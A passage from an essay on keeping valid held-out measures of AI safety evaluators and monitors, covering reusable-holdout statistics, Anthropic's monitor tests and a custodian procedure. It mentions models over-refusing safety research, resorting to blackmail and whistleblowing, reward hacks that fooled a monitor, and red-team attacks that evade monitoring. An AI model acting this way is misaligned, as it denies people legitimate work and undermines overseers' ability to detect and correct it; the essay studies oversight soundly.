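The rule has no minimum margin, so a version that catches one more transcript than the old best uses up one of the seven improvements. A laboratory could require a larger gain, say ten transcripts, without weakening the guarantee, because each answer would still be one bit. The laboratory also has to keep the measured rates from developers until the search is over. If developers see the rate at the third improvement and continue searching, the histories in the table no longer cover everything that might have influenced their choices.

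Answering with one bit also avoids much of the trouble that arises when an evaluator has many scores. Allouah and Duchi designed a Frontier Ladder for that case, which keeps a new set of scores only if it clearly beats all earlier ones under some weighting of the criteria. It does not escape the growth in test-set size that they proved for benchmarks with many criteria. *TAME* (2026), a framework for AI systems that improve themselves, reports only whether it accepted a change. Its error bound for T rounds, m versions per round and K categories of cases, with a new hidden set after k acceptances, is

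ε = √((k ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT/δ)) / 2n)

where δ is the chance that any estimate is off by more than ε. With 400 hidden transcripts per category, 50 rounds of one version each, three acceptances and δ = 0.05, the error is 15.6 points for one kind of harm and 16.5 points for ten. Adding categories barely widens the bound, but ten kinds of harm would take 4,000 hidden transcripts.

### REUSE

A laboratory may care less about the exact miss rate than about whether each new version is really better than the last. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, 2026) developed a method called REUSE to answer that question for AI agents that rewrite themselves. It would work the same way for versions of an evaluator.

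In each round, REUSE runs the current version and a candidate on every hidden case and compares them only on the cases where one is right and the other wrong. If the candidate were no better, it would win at most half of these disagreements on average. REUSE calculates the probability that fair coin flips would give the candidate at least as many wins as it got, and accepts the candidate if this probability is small enough. Developers learn only whether REUSE accepted the candidate or, when there are several, which one it accepted, if any.

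How small is small enough depends on the history. REUSE starts with a total error probability α, such as 5 percent, and divides it among all the sequences of decisions that might have occurred. With one candidate per round, the share for a test in round t after p acceptances is

α / (t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p))

The first factor divides the budget over the rounds, and the second divides it over the possible numbers of acceptances. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways the p acceptances could be distributed among the earlier rounds. The shares add up to no more than α, however long the search runs. REUSE uses part of each share for the coin test and the rest for estimating the size of the improvement.

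In this example, α is 5 percent and half of each share goes to the test. In round 1, the share is 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 1) = 0.0125, so the test gets 0.00625. If the two versions disagree on 20 transcripts, 16 wins are enough for the candidate to pass, because the probability of at least 16 heads in 20 fair coin flips is 0.0059. In round 10, after three acceptances, the share is 0.05 / (110 × 20 × 84), and the test gets about 0.00000014. Even 20 wins out of 20 would fail, since the probability of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million. A candidate that wins every disagreement would need at least 23 wins to pass.

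| Round | Earlier acceptances | Budget for the test | Wins needed in 20 disagreements | Wins needed in 40 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00625 | 16 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.00069 | 18 | 31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00011 | 19 | 32 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.00000014 | impossible | 36 |

The invented laboratory's complete repair changed 40 verdicts on the 400 fresh transcripts, correcting 30 and spoiling 10, a net improvement of 5 points. REUSE would accept this repair as the first candidate but reject it in round 10. After three acceptances, 36 of the 40 changes would have to be corrections, an improvement of 8 points. Developers with a limited hidden set should therefore save it for changes they expect to bring large improvements, instead of testing every edit.

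A larger hidden set lets REUSE detect smaller improvements. If two versions disagree on a tenth of all cases, the smallest improvement it can reliably detect with 5,000 cases is about 1.4 points in round 1 and 2.5 points in round 10 after three acceptances. Some increase in this minimum over time is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of acceptance rules, someone who adapts to the decisions can eventually force a false acceptance unless the rule becomes stricter at a comparable rate.

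REUSE was tested on classifying forest cover from map data. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the search reused a hidden set of either 2,000 or 10,000 cases. Each method was run 30 times at each set size, with different random seeds. Another 50,000 cases, which no method used, showed whether each accepted change was a real improvement.

| Method, with 2,000 hidden cases | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | True improvement by the end | Overstatement on the hidden set |
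|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best-scoring change | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Population search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points | 0.47 points |
| Fixed budget for every test (Bonferroni) | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

The population search did worst, with 20.7 percent of its acceptances false. REUSE had no false acceptances at either size, but keeping the best-scoring change produced an equally good classifier, and the hidden set overstated that classifier's improvement by less than half a point. This agrees with the evidence from Kaggle that ordinary reuse of a few thousand hidden cases does little damage.

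REUSE's advantage over the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5 percent equally among all 1,600 possible tests, is harder to explain. If all eight candidates are tested on the hidden set, REUSE's test is looser than Bonferroni's only in the first six rounds, and it becomes stricter as soon as it has accepted anything. The error budget alone therefore cannot explain why REUSE gained 7.02 points and Bonferroni only 2.35. Another difference probably contributed, such as first choosing the strongest candidate on the development data, which the theory permits. With 10,000 hidden cases, the gains were much closer, at 7.19 points for REUSE and 6.90 for Bonferroni.

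Another limitation for a safety evaluator is that REUSE tests one score at a time. On a hidden set of harmful transcripts, an evaluator that flags everything would be right whenever it disagreed with another version, so the laboratory would need a separate test for false alarms. Sun and colleagues leave guarantees for several measures at once to future work. REUSE also certifies improvement rather than the miss rate. It keeps a running lower limit on the total gain since the first version and hides that limit from developers during the search, but someone still has to measure the first version's miss rate.

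*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) counts histories in much the same way for coding agents. For example, there are 19,600 ways to reach a third acceptance in 50 tests. Before the search begins, it uses such counts to calculate how many hidden cases the validation needs. It would be sensible for a safety team to do this calculation first too.

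### The price in hidden cases

The simplest alternative to these methods is to divide the hidden cases into batches and test each version on a new batch. The table compares the error that each approach allows at 95 percent confidence when developers test 50 versions.

| Approach | 400 hidden cases | 5,000 hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen version, tested once | 6.8 points | 1.9 points |
| One-bit answers, at the seventh improvement | 16.6 points | 4.7 points |
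| Ladder | 44 points | 18 points |
| A new batch for each of the 50 versions | 69 points | 19.5 points |
| Thresholdout | no useful guarantee | no useful guarantee |

The one-bit method is far better than separate batches because it scores each version on the whole hidden set. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, since its guarantee covers only the versions that set a record, while separate batches give an estimate for all 50. The Ladder and Thresholdout rank low partly because their proofs are loose and partly because they have real weaknesses. Both did well in their own experiments, with 4,000 and 10,000 hidden cases. Those experiments are evidence that the methods usually work, but they do not guarantee it.

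Even with these methods, a laboratory can use a set of 400 transcripts for only a few decisions between clearly different versions, and cannot use it to certify a low miss rate after repeated use. To show that an evaluator with a measured miss rate of 3 percent has a true rate below 4 percent, the laboratory would need about 4,000 hidden harmful transcripts at the first improvement and 15,500 at the seventh.

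### What the guarantees assume

All of these calculations assume that the hidden cases are independent random draws from the population. If the 400 cases carried only as much information as 73 unrelated transcripts, as in the earlier example of 40 ideas, the one-bit errors would range from roughly 20 to 39 points instead of 8.4 to 16.6. The hidden cases must also have been chosen without using the first version, and must not have been used to build it. The population must stay the same, because the guarantees do not cover a distribution shift.

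Reusing a held-out set also requires that developers never read the hidden cases. Telling AI agents not to look is a weak safeguard. The experiments in *What Fits* kept the validation files out of the agents' workspace and had a separate program return the answers. A language model could still have seen the cases during its original training. The experimenters thought this was unlikely to explain their results, because the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, but they could not rule it out.

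Finally, a laboratory must set the limits before the first test and count every test towards them. It loses the guarantee if it runs its search and then picks the number of allowed improvements that gives the narrowest interval. The guarantee also fails if two teams test their evaluators on the same hidden set, share their results, and each count only the answers they received themselves.

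## How a laboratory could keep a valid held-out measure of safety

A laboratory that wants these guarantees has to decide who collects the hidden cases, who may read them and who counts the tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, warns that a model can overfit an alignment evaluation it never trained on if developers repeatedly change its training in response to the results, especially when each change has many adjustable parts. A long prompt can overfit more than a threshold because it has more parts to adjust.

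### What Anthropic keeps out of training

Anthropic compares its safeguard to the usual division into training, validation and test data. When an audit or a monitor reveals a problem in a model, staff build a simple static test that recreates it and compare possible fixes on that test. The training data for the fix come from a different source. The audits and monitors serve as the test set, so Anthropic does not train on them or use them to choose between fixes.

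In one case, a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance between safety datasets, which had led the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests, so a fall in refusals of those requests would be good evidence that the fix generalised. This approach can be slow, and a fix for models that resorted to blackmail took several months. Anthropic has left some other behaviours alone, such as whistleblowing, because it has not analysed their causes thoroughly enough.

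Anthropic acknowledges that the separation is incomplete. A laboratory uses a final test set only once, but Anthropic consults its audits and monitors repeatedly and sometimes acts on the results, so they influence training indirectly. Accidents can also break the separation, as when a technical error exposed the model's chain of thought to the code that calculates rewards in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes.

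Anthropic concluded in April that the risk of overfitting its alignment evaluations was low. It published another risk report in August, and the blogger thezvi (2026) was more worried about overfitting than the company was. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi argues that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage its work towards that measure even if it never trains on it.

### How Anthropic tests its monitors

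These precautions separate the model from its evaluators. A valid miss rate requires developers to test an evaluator on cases they did not use to tune it, and the precautions do not ensure this.

Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90 percent of them often enough that Anthropic would have rated each as a severe issue. The hacks it missed included some that completed only the graded part of a task, and one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. The test is a useful check on known cases only until developers use the missed hacks to repair the monitor.

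Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use the model. It replaced a monitor that gave its verdict immediately with one that reasons first, and tested both:

| Test cases | Number | Earlier monitor | Later monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from an internal red team exercise | 5 | caught 4 | caught 5 |
| Internal transcripts showing recklessness or a security risk | 7 | caught 6 | caught 5 |
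| Attack strategies from a METR red-teamer | 10 | stopped 5 | stopped 7.5 |
| Runs in which the model completed a forbidden side task | 69 | caught 70% | caught 93% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | not given | flagged 0.3% | flagged 1% |

Several of these sets are too small to measure a miss rate. A monitor that catches five transcripts out of five could still have a true miss rate of 45 percent, and one that catches five out of seven could have a true catch rate anywhere from 29 to 96 percent. The set of 69 runs shows a clear improvement, but the later monitor also flagged more than three times as much ordinary traffic, so it may have caught more partly because it flagged everything more readily.

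Counting METR's results by strategy was a good decision, because many transcripts of one strategy can provide little more information than a single transcript. Anthropic reports that the red-teamer mostly worked against the earlier monitor, which could have made that monitor look worse than it was. But the red-teamer had not made repeated attempts against either monitor to find the attacks that fooled only the earlier one.

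A second stage then discards 95 percent of the flagged transcripts and gives human researchers summaries of the most worrying ones. To test this stage, Anthropic planted the five red team transcripts in a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. Anthropic regularly updates the second stage's filters without measuring how many true positives the new filters discard. According to thezvi, the August report shows that the second stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases lost most of the true positives. If the first stage of a monitor caught 90 percent of unsafe transcripts and the second passed on 40 percent of those, the researchers would see only 36 percent of the unsafe transcripts. The whole system would have a miss rate of 64 percent, but measuring the first stage alone would give 10 percent.

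Anthropic's researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from automated audits. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches and other methods that did not depend on a model's scores, and found few important misses. Reading transcripts can reveal misses, but measuring the miss rate this way takes a lot of reading when unsafe behaviour is rare. In the invented example, where 3,000 harmful transcripts per million pass as safe, a reviewer would have to read more than 300 unflagged transcripts on average to find one miss.

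### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. It applies Anthropic's idea of separate layers to the evaluator itself:

1. A custodian, who does not work on the evaluator, divides the red team's transcripts into three parts before any developer reads them.
2. Developers read the first part, the development set, and repair the evaluator with it.
3. They compare versions on the second part, the validation set, but learn only whether a version has beaten the best one so far.
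4. They freeze the version they want to use.
5. The custodian runs the frozen version once on the third part, the final test set.
6. The laboratory publishes the miss rates on the first and third parts and the overfitting gap between them.
7. Developers receive the third part as new development cases, and the red team collects replacements.
8. The laboratory uses the new version to rescore older models.

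The custodian has to divide the cases by attack family, keeping together all the transcripts that come from one idea. If the custodian divided the transcripts one by one, nearly every idea in the final test set would also appear in the development set. An evaluator that had learned to catch every variation on the ideas its developers had read about, but nothing else, would then score almost perfectly on the final test while remaining as bad as ever at judging new ideas. Assigning whole families at random avoids this and still draws all three parts from the same source.

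Transcripts by the same red teamer may also resemble one another, even when the ideas behind them differ. With dozens of red teamers, the custodian can assign each person's work to a single part. With only three or four, this would make the parts too different, because one person's attacks may be much harder to catch than another's. The custodian would then do better to spread each person's families evenly over the parts and set aside the work of one extra person as a separate test of distribution shift.

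The red team should look for harmful transcripts without consulting the evaluator and keep every one it finds, so that the set does not favour attacks that fool the current version. The final test set also needs safe transcripts to measure the false alarm rate. About 1,500 independent safe transcripts are enough to measure a rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point.

People who do not edit the evaluator should label the final test set. Agreement among AI judges is no substitute for their labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a language model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five AI judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement between the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the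 study's criteria. If a laboratory used a panel of AI judges as its reference, its evaluator's measured error rate could therefore fall without the evaluator's verdicts becoming more accurate.

During tuning, developers may use the development set however they like, including pasting its transcripts into the prompt. The validation set needs more protection, particularly if AI agents do the tuning, since they could try far more versions than a human team. Software should count the agents' tests and block their access to the hidden files.

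A laboratory has to freeze everything that can change a verdict: the prompt, the threshold, the filters, the code that reads the judge's answer and the underlying model. The model is easy to overlook. In April, Anthropic's main monitor of prompts and completions ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and by the August report it ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Even with the same instructions, a monitor running on a different model is a new evaluator and needs a new test. *Agreement Without Alignment* offers a simple way to prove that nothing has changed. Before its evaluation began, it recorded the rubrics, the judge settings, the sample and the order of the tests in one file and computed a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. A laboratory could give such a hash to the custodian before the final test.

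### How many cases the final test needs

Suppose an evaluator misses none of n independent harmful transcripts. At 95 percent confidence, the highest true miss rate compatible with this result is the solution of

(1 − miss rate)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an evaluator misses none of 300 transcripts, its true miss rate is therefore below about 1 percent. If it misses one, the laboratory needs about 470 transcripts to establish the same limit, and if it misses two, about 630.

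A test with 300 transcripts and no misses allowed is hard to pass, even for an evaluator whose true miss rate is below the limit. If that rate is 0.5 percent, half the limit, the evaluator will miss at least one transcript 78 percent of the time. To give it an 80 percent chance of passing, the laboratory would need about 1,950 independent transcripts and could then allow up to 12 misses. The laboratory should do this calculation before it collects the cases, because otherwise it may fail a good evaluator and be tempted to test it again.

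Real transcripts come in families, which reduces the information they provide. If each family has m transcripts, and the verdicts on two transcripts from the same family have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 400 transcripts in 40 families of ten with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 400 / 3.7, or about 108. If the evaluator misses none of the 400, the limit on its miss rate is 2.8 percent, compared with 0.75 percent for 400 independent transcripts. A correlation does not fully describe how misses cluster, but the 2.8 percent limit is still safe to use if the families are independent. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no pattern of misses with that correlation would then allow a higher rate.

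| Final test set (correlation 0.3 within families) | Transcripts | Effective number | Highest miss rate compatible with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 families of 10 | 400 | 108 | 2.8% |
| 40 families of 20 | 800 | 119 | 2.5% |
| 80 families of 5 | 400 | 182 | 1.7% |
| 200 families of 2 | 400 | 308 | 1.0% |
| 400 families of 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.75% |

Doubling the number of transcripts per family from ten to twenty doubles the labelling but hardly improves the limit. With 40 families, even an unlimited number of transcripts would count as no more than 133 independent ones. A red team should therefore spend its time on new ideas and collect only a few transcripts of each. To reach an effective number of 300 with ten transcripts per family, it would need 1,110 transcripts from 111 ideas.

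Anthropic's main alignment test has a sensible design in this respect. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions on each model, two from each of about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. If results from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the 2,300 sessions would count as about 1,770 independent ones. Even if both sessions from each scenario always gave the same result, they would count as about 1,150.

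A test without misses doesn't show how misses cluster, so the laboratory has to estimate the correlation within families from other data, such as an earlier version's verdicts. Without such data, it can count families instead of transcripts. If an evaluator misses nothing in 40 independent families, it would probably miss something in fewer than 7.2 percent of all such families, which would put its miss rate below 7.2 percent as well. That limit holds for any correlation within families.

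If the evaluator misses some transcripts, the laboratory can calculate a range for the miss rate by resampling whole families. It draws 40 families at random from the 40 it has, allowing repeats, and calculates the miss rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results. *Agreement Without Alignment* used this method with 10,000 resamples of whole articles and conversations. In the invented example, the evaluator missed 60 of 400 fresh transcripts. If the 400 came in 40 families of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 23 percent, compared with 12 to 19 percent if the transcripts were independent. The 2 percent the developers measured on their own cases would still be far too low.

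### Urgent fixes, costs and ageing cases

A laboratory should not leave a known failure in place to protect a statistic, and sealing cases does not require it to. When the final test reveals a serious failure, developers should read the missed cases and fix the deployed evaluator the same day. The laboratory should then report that it has not yet measured the improved evaluator's miss rate, and give the rate for the last version it tested. It can measure the improved version on the next set of new cases.

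If a red teamer finds a dangerous weakness while collecting cases for the sealed part, they should report it at once, and the custodian should move the whole family of cases to the development set. But if this happens often, the sealed part will lose its most serious cases, and the final miss rate will cover only those that remain. The laboratory should therefore report how many families it removed and why.

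The strongest practical argument against the procedure is the amount of work it requires from the red team. However, a laboratory needs a new final test set only for each version whose miss rate it wants to publish, not for every edit. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic expects to publish such reports every three to six months. A new final test set for each report would mean two to four sets a year. With 40 families in each set, the red team would need 80 to 160 new attack ideas a year for the final tests alone, though the laboratory would then reuse those families in the development set.

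AI systems can write attacks much more cheaply than people, but their attacks may be too easy to catch. In METR's exercise, Anthropic's later monitor did well on 14 of 15 groups of attacks that a model had written, but stopped only 7.5 of the 10 strategies that a person had devised with moderate effort. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic grouped the model's attacks by how much the model knew about the best human strategy. Still, a laboratory that used only attacks written by AI could easily underestimate its evaluator's miss rate. It should include enough attacks written by people to check whether the evaluator catches both kinds equally well.

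Sealed cases also go out of date. A new model may write differently from the one that produced the transcripts, and attackers may have switched methods. The custodian can reduce the first problem by sealing the attack instructions along with the transcripts. Shortly before the final test, the red team runs those instructions on the current model, and people label the new transcripts. This won't work for attacks the new model resists, since they no longer produce harmful transcripts.

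The laboratory needs a sample of real use to find out whether attackers have changed their methods. thezvi suggests that a monitor should check every output with some small probability, however harmless it seems. People reading a random sample of these outputs would occasionally find a type of harm that the red team had not thought of. The sample would contain too few unsafe transcripts to estimate the miss rate precisely, but it could show that real use had changed.

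### What a decision to ship or rework reveals

Even a final test that returns only "pass" or "fail" reveals something about the sealed cases. If the evaluator fails, its developers will rework it, and the laboratory may want to test the new version on the same cases. Those cases would then be a validation set, but they would still be useful. Suppose the laboratory decides in advance to allow at most three attempts, stop at the first pass, and tell developers only that a version failed. Because developers receive the same feedback after every failure, there is only one possible sequence of versions, and the union bound has to cover just three. An evaluator that misses none of 300 independent transcripts then has a miss rate below 1.4 percent, compared with 1 percent if only one attempt were allowed. With ten attempts, the limit would be about 1.8 percent.

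The leak is this small only if developers learn nothing else, such as how many transcripts the evaluator missed or what kind of harm those transcripts involved. If a laboratory wants to give developers useful feedback after a failure, it should release the whole set to them and collect a new one.

A planned model release can also influence decisions about the evaluator. If the model looks unsafe just before release, people will have a reason to look for the evaluator's false alarms, and if it looks safe, they will have less reason to look for misses. Freezing the evaluator before it scores the new model removes this temptation. If the developers later find a genuine mistake in the evaluator, the laboratory can correct it and publish both the original and corrected scores.

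### Comparing models across versions of the evaluator

Laboratories use safety scores to compare models. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Opus 5, but less than Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Such a comparison is informative only if the same evaluator judged all the models in the same way. If the evaluator improved between two releases, the newer model might look worse only because the evaluator detected more misaligned behaviour.

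Suppose the invented laboratory has an older model that behaves unsafely in 2 percent of transcripts and a newer one that does so in 1.5 percent. Version 1 of the evaluator misses 20 percent of unsafe transcripts and flags 1 percent of safe ones. The repaired version misses 15 percent of unsafe transcripts and flags 1.5 percent of safe ones.

| Share of transcripts flagged (invented) | Version 1 | Repaired version |
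|---|---|---|
| Older model, 2% unsafe | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Newer model, 1.5% unsafe | 2.2% | 2.8% |

If the laboratory scored each model only with the evaluator it had at the time, its published safety score would rise from 2.6 to 2.8 percent, and the newer model would seem less safe. But when either version of the evaluator is applied to both models, the newer model scores as safer. The laboratory should therefore keep the transcripts from older models and run every new version of the evaluator on them. It should also run the old version on the new model, to show how much of any change comes from the evaluator. It is best to do this as soon as the new version is ready, because the old version cannot run once the provider withdraws the model it was built on.

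Rescoring can introduce a bias of its own if developers used the older model's transcripts to repair the evaluator. The evaluator will then miss a smaller share of that model's unsafe transcripts than of the newer model's. In the invented example, it would miss 2 percent of the older model's and 15 percent of the newer model's. If both models behaved unsafely in 2 percent of transcripts and the false alarm rate were 1 percent, it would flag 2.94 percent of the older model's transcripts and 2.68 percent of the newer one's. The newer model would look safer even though both behaved unsafely equally often. To prevent this, the laboratory should exclude all development set transcripts, and any others from the same families, when it rescores an older model.

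Stored transcripts are not enough if the test scenarios have also changed. With Petri, for example, a new auditor or a new set of seeds produces different conversations. The laboratory then has to rerun the older models on the new test, which takes more compute but gives a fair comparison.

### Who should keep the sealed cases

The custodian could be a separate team within the laboratory, and for small laboratories this may be the only practical choice. But an internal team answers to the same managers who want to release the model, and outsiders cannot confirm that the developers never saw the cases. An outside organisation could offer stronger assurance.

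Anthropic has already given confidential material to an outside reviewer, METR. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether removing them was appropriate. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR used non-public information from Anthropic and still published its view that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. A custodian would need the same freedom to publish, since a final miss rate is of little use to the public if the laboratory can suppress a bad one.

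METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this kind of assessment to four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR declared that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. A custodian could make a similar declaration about a final test, telling readers whether the laboratory had withheld anything that affected the result.

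In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given staff at METR access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. An assessor with access can check which cases developers used to tune an evaluator and how many versions they tested. Custody is a different arrangement, in which a custodian holds cases that the developers cannot open and decides when to use them. The new agreements could make custody easier to set up, since the assessors already work with the laboratories' confidential systems.

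The laboratory will not want to hand its evaluator to a custodian, so the test will probably run on the laboratory's own computers, where ordinary logging could store every sealed transcript. Before the test, the laboratory would need to switch off that logging or give the custodian control of the logs. The transcripts could also carry canary strings, unique markers that help developers filter documents out of training data. Anthropic already uses them to keep public alignment tests out of its training. Canary strings help prevent accidental training on the transcripts, but they do not stop a developer who decides to read the files.

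The custodian should also have no part in repairing the evaluator. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic then patched. Those attacks are now development cases. If the same person also wrote the sealed cases, many might rely on similar ideas, and the final test would partly measure how well Anthropic had patched the weaknesses it already knew about. An organisation that does both jobs should give them to different people and keep their attack families separate.

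The custodian should hold a random share of the laboratory's attack families as well as its own attacks. Its red team will probably use different methods from the laboratory's, so with its own attacks alone it would be hard to tell overfitting from distribution shift.

If several laboratories use the same custodian, each should have its own sealed cases or a strict limit on tests. A case becomes less useful once any laboratory has opened it, because developers change jobs, publish their findings and share attack data. The custodian should therefore retire a family of cases for every laboratory as soon as one has read it. This reduces the savings from sharing sets, although laboratories could still save money by splitting the cost of labels and safe transcripts.
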